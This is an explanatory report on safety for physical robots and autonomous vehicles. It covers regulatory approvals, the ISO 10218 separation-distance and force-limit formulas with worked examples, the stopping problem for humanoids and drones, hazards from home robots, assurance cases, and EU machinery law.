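The best evidence that regulators can refuse approval is that they have withdrawn it. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the 2023 crash, and three years later it withdrew approval for freeway driving from Waymo, the market leader. Initial refusals are harder to find. General Motors asked NHTSA in 2022 for an exemption for a Cruise vehicle without a steering wheel, and withdrew the request in 2024 after more than two years without a decision. The lack of a decision kept the vehicle off the road without revealing whether the agency considered it unsafe.

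Outsiders can check these conditions only if they can see what officials decided and why. Tesla's confidential answer may contain excellent evidence, and NHTSA can read it, but the public must wait for the agency to give its reasons. In the Zoox case, NHTSA (2026) published a 14-page notice. A passenger who hears that the federal government has approved the vehicle might conclude that officials found that it drives well, but would learn from the notice that officials could not require it to.

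## Robots among people: how far can limits on speed and force replace understanding?

A worker outside the fence around a factory robot arm doesn't need to know how well the arm's software plans its movements, because the arm cannot reach past the fence and stops when someone opens the gate. Bad planning by the software might ruin the workpieces, but it could not hurt anyone outside.

Fences take up space, and some jobs go faster when a person and a robot share them, so ISO 10218, the main international safety standard for industrial robots, allows protections other than fences. The part about installing robots, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), covers speed and separation monitoring, in which the robot slows or stops as somebody approaches, and power and force limiting, in which the robot may touch people but not hard enough to injure them.

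The standard's drafters avoided the term "collaborative robot" because only a complete application, not a robot alone, can be safe for people to work alongside. The same arm could be harmless carrying a box of tissues and dangerous carrying a hot metal bolt.

### How close a person may come

In a typical shared cell, a laser scanner measures the distance to the nearest person. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes two zones around the robot. When a person enters the outer zone, the robot slows steadily as they come closer, and it stops when they reach the inner zone. If the inner zone ends 1.1 metres from the robot and the outer zone ends at 2.1 metres, the robot runs at half speed when somebody is 1.6 metres away.

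The inner zone must be large enough for the robot to stop before a person walking towards it can reach it. Himmelsbach, Wendt and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency*, give the formula for this protective separation distance, which comes from a 2016 specification called ISO/TS 15066:

S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

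Suppose a person walks at 1.6 m/s towards a robot that is approaching them at 1 m/s. The robot takes 0.1 seconds to react and another 0.3 seconds to stop.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| S_h | How far the person walks while the robot reacts and stops | 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.3) = 0.64 m |
| S_r | How far the robot moves before it starts to brake | 1 × 0.1 = 0.10 m |
| S_s | How far the robot moves while braking | 0.15 m |
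| C | How far a hand or other body part can enter the zone before the sensor detects it | } |
| Z_d | Possible error in the person's measured position | } 0.20 m together |
| Z_r | Possible error in the robot's measured position | } |
| S_p | Protective separation distance | 1.09 m |

The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 absorbed most of the older specification and has a mandatory annex on separation distance. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) compares the editions and traces the formulas to this annex.

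The formula has no term for the planner. Engineers need to know the robot's top speed, reaction time and braking, all of which they can measure. If they replaced the planner with a neural network that chose movements at random, the distance would still be 1.09 metres, provided a separate safety controller limited the robot to 1 m/s.

They do have to understand the assumptions about people. Someone running at 3 m/s would cover 1.2 metres while the robot stopped, which raises the distance to 1.65 metres. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) assumes a human speed of only 0.8 m/s for a small shared workspace, which would reduce the distance in the example to 0.77 metres. ISO 10218 covers only workplaces where the people near the robot are working adults. An employer can train them and forbid running, but both are harder with young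 children at home.

Engineers can also estimate how often the stop itself will fail. A Siemens reference design for an emergency stop has a button, a safety computer and two switches that cut the power. It has an estimated 7.35 dangerous failures per billion hours, or about one every 15,500 years of continuous running. Nobody could calculate such a figure for a learned planner, but safety here doesn't depend on having one.

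### How hard a robot may hit

Power and force limiting replaces the minimum distance with a maximum speed. *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) explains that the limit depends on how much energy a part of the body can absorb. If F is the highest acceptable force, k the stiffness of that body part, and m_r and m_h the effective masses of the robot and the body part, the maximum speed is

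v = (F/√k) × √(1/m_r + 1/m_h)

For illustration, take a robot with an effective mass of 5 kg, a force limit of 200 newtons and a stiffness of 50,000 newtons per metre. It could hit a free hand weighing 0.6 kg at up to 1.2 m/s without exceeding the force limit, because the hand moves away easily. For a chest with an effective mass of 40 kg, the same force limit and stiffness would restrict the robot to 0.4 m/s. Real limits also differ between body parts, so engineers have to work out which parts the robot could hit.

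The calculation also assumes blunt contact. A robot carrying a knife or a hot bolt can injure someone at a speed that would be harmless with an empty gripper, so somebody has to check what it will pick up. If a learned system chooses what to pick up, its choices affect safety even when the arm's force stays within the limit.

### Why factories want learned perception in the safeguard

A robot that stops whenever someone comes near may get little done. Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, simulated an arm that worked near a moving person for 15,000 seconds. The arm completed 41 laps of its task with standard separation monitoring, and 994 with a controller that let it swerve and also used the person's acceleration to predict how close they would come. But the swerves took the arm off its path, where it could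 hit equipment or confuse the worker, so Parma and colleagues developed another version that kept much closer to the path.

Other researchers want the robot to recognise what is near it. Bricher and Müller (2025), in *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods*, used neural networks to locate parts of the body, so that the robot could move faster near a hand than near a head. This shortened the task by up to 15% compared with conventional safety equipment. They say their system is neither certified nor ready for use.

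The safeguard in such a design depends on a learned component, as it does in a car whose guard takes its list of pedestrians from the main perception software. If the network mistakes a head for a hand, the robot will go too fast and the speed formula won't prevent an injury. A factory might reasonably prefer the laser scanner to a gain of 15%. The gain in Parma's simulation is much more tempting, but achieving it safely depends mainly on tracking people accurately. Parma and colleagues report that certified sensors for this have begun to reach the market.

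### Robots that fall when the power goes off

Cutting the power makes an arm bolted to the floor safe, but it makes a walking humanoid fall over. Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026) call this the "fail-passive gap" in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*. Stopping too abruptly can also make the robot fall. If it is told to stop while one foot is in the air, it generally has to finish the step first.

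Ding and colleagues at Siemens built a test cell in which a Unitree G1 humanoid carried a small cube between two workstations. Companies rarely publish assurance cases for robots in service, but this laboratory study contains much of what such a case would need. Its main claim is that if somebody crosses a light curtain or presses the emergency stop, the robot will come to a balanced standstill and stay there until a person resets it. It must also stand still if the radio link fails.

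The evidence comes from data sheets, configured limits and measurements. Detecting a person and sending the stop signal normally takes about a tenth of a second, and the robot then needs between 0.3 and 1 second to stop. Ding and colleagues put the worst total at about 1.1 seconds. A person walking at 1.6 m/s covers 1.76 metres in that time, which is more than the 1.5-metre width of the cell, and the robot may be moving towards them. The total would be nearly 1.3 seconds if the radio message took as long as the system allows before treating the link as broken.

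To test the claim about the radio link, Ding and colleagues broke the connection in four ways, three times each. The robot stopped within 1.3 seconds every time, without falling. These 12 successes are encouraging, but they are still consistent with a robot that falls in about one case in five. The team has not yet measured how the robot's stopping distance changes with speed or how often false alarms interrupt it, and a laboratory demonstration cannot show how well the claim would hold after years of factory work.

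The study does show exactly which evidence is missing. Engineers can use established methods to assess the light curtain, the emergency stop and the safety computer, but not the robot's own computer or its proprietary balancing software, which replace the two power switches in the Siemens reference design. The software has to keep working after the stop, and nobody has established how often it fails. Ding and colleagues discuss a neural network that predicts whether the robot can still stop safely. The network could reduce the risk, but assessors would then need evidence about it too.

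*Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) mentions a Unitree H1 humanoid that lost control and damaged equipment in July 2025. It also cites a lawsuit in which a former Figure AI safety engineer alleged that the company's humanoids could hit with more than twice the force needed to fracture an adult's skull.

The international standard for these machines, ISO 25785-1 (*Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*), is still a committee draft on which experts are commenting. It covers robots that need active control to stay balanced. *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built*, by Novanta, a robot parts supplier that takes part in the drafting, reports that work began in July 2025 on a three-year timetable. That would put publication around mid-2028. In China, a draft guideline proposes at least 100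 humanoid standards by 2028, according to People's Daily's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026).

ISO 25785-1 will not cover drones, for which stopping is even harder. A four-rotor drone can hover only while its battery, motors and control software work. If a 2 kg drone lost power 20 metres up, it would hit the ground about two seconds later at around 70 km/h, ignoring air resistance. Its energy would be about 390 joules, roughly a thousand times what the hand in the earlier example could absorb. A parachute would help if it had time to open. Otherwise the operator has to keep people out of the area below or show that the drone will almost never fall.

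### Harm without force in the home

A home robot that moves slowly, weighs little, has padded arms and can exert only limited force could still give someone the wrong medicine, let a small child out of the front door, or leave the stove on and burn the house down.

Homes can have other kinds of guards. A stove with its own timer or heat sensor can switch itself off whatever the robot does, and a locked cabinet keeps the robot away from the medicine. But each guard covers one hazard, and a robot that can do most household jobs creates more hazards than anyone is likely to list. People at home may not step in to stop the robot either, since participants in the overtrust experiments readily followed a robot they knew to be faulty.

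The relevant standard, ISO 13482, dates from 2014. Its revision, described in ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, covers robots for personal and commercial use and sets requirements for physical contact with people. ISO lists the revision as a final draft awaiting approval, although the testing company Intertek already advertises a webinar on "EN ISO 13482:2026".

The revision may not settle much for general-purpose home robots. IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026) presents the criticism of Jae-Seong Lee, a technology policy researcher in South Korea, who says the proposed update covers how to identify hazards and assess risks but sets no limits and proposes no test methods for the complexities of people and robots working together. A manufacturer could therefore identify the stove as a hazard and still have to decide for itself how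 much evidence is enough.

### Integrity levels or assurance cases

When a learned function has to prevent harm, engineers need a way to judge whether it is good enough. Conventional standards use safety integrity levels (SILs). Engineers rate the risk to determine the level, and a table lists suitable measures for developing and testing software at that level.

*Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (Adler and Klaes, 2022) argues that this approach does not suit machine learning. The standards never state how effective the software measures have to be, so nobody can say which tests of a neural network would be equally effective. The numerical targets are also very strict. At SIL 4, the highest level, a safety function may fail at most once in every 10,000 times it is needed. Adler and Klaes estimate that learned classifiers make errors on common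 tasks at a rate between one in ten and one in 1,000. Current models do better on many tasks, but a developer would still have to demonstrate the error rate in the conditions where the robot will work.

They propose an assurance case instead. The developer first has to show that conventional software could not reasonably do the job, and that other parts of the system limit the harm if the network fails. The developer then argues that dangerous failures are as rare as practicable and, separately, that they are rare enough to meet a numerical target. This order seems sensible because it keeps learned functions out of places where a laser scanner would be enough.

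The case also has to state its assumptions, which a completed table of measures would not include. For example, if an infrared camera detects workers by their body heat, one assumption is that their clothing lets enough heat through. Knowing this, the factory can restrict what people wear near the robot.

Adler and Klaes discussed the idea at a workshop with industry experts, German statutory accident insurers, and people from workplace safety and standards bodies. One problem that emerged was that two auditors might disagree about whether to accept the same case. Competing guidelines for structuring a case make this worse. A shared case may also require suppliers to reveal trade secrets. Checklists can be faster and cheaper. Few people know enough about both safety engineering and data science to write or audit a case.

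Disagreement between auditors is probably the most serious objection, because a manufacturer could look for the most lenient auditor. Auditors who use a table will agree more often, but their agreement is of little value if nobody knows whether the table's measures work for neural networks. In an article for KAN, Germany's commission for occupational safety and standardisation, Adler and Kläs suggest that regulators specify the most important safety claims and leave the detailed argument to developers. Auditors would then at least judge the same claims.

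### What European law will require

The European Union's Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, replacing the Machinery Directive. Changes to the EU AI Act's timetable do not postpone that date, according to Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026).

The Regulation has special requirements for machines with "self-evolving behaviour". A manufacturer's risk assessment must include hazards that could foreseeably arise as the behaviour changes after sale. The control system must keep the machine within its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct the machine at any time. If software performs a safety function, the machine must be able to record data about its safety decisions, and the data must remain available for a year.

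If machine learning with self-evolving behaviour performs the safety function, an independent body must be involved in the assessment, so the manufacturer cannot declare compliance on its own. This would not apply to an arm with a learned planner and a conventional scanner, because the scanner provides the protection. It is less clear whether "self-evolving" covers a network that learned from data but no longer changes once the machine is on sale. Such a network can still miss a person, so excluding it would leave out much of the risk.

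Engineers can often enforce the requirement about movement space without understanding the learned part of the system. Keeping a machine to its defined task is harder. For example, a robot that makes soup and leaves the stove on has stayed in the kitchen and done roughly what its owner asked, but it has created a fire hazard.

### Which tasks physical limits can cover

Physical limits are enough when the robot can hurt people only by hitting or trapping them, when it stays safe after it stops, and when conventional equipment can enforce the limits. Several common tasks differ in which of these conditions they meet.

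| Task | Are physical limits enough? | Evidence needed about learned behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Arm working behind a fence | Yes, for people outside | None |
| Arm that stops for workers detected by a laser scanner | Yes, if it carries nothing harmful and people don't run | None |
| Arm that moves faster near a hand than near a head | No | How often the network confuses parts of the body |
| Humanoid carrying boxes beside workers | No | Whether any learned balance control keeps it upright when it stops mid-step |
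| Drone over ground with nobody on it | Yes, if it cannot leave the area | None |
| Drone over a crowd | No, unless it is too light to injure anyone | How often any learned flight control fails, and whether the drone can then land safely |
| Home robot that cooks | Only for collisions | What it does with heat, knives and food, including when nobody is watching |

Designers can sometimes avoid the need for this evidence by changing the robot or its task. A factory could put a humanoid's arms on a wide, heavy wheeled base that would stay upright if the power failed, or keep people far enough away that a falling humanoid couldn't hit them. The maker of a home robot could limit it to folding laundry and would then have much less to prove, but the robot would probably disappoint buyers who wanted it to cook as well.
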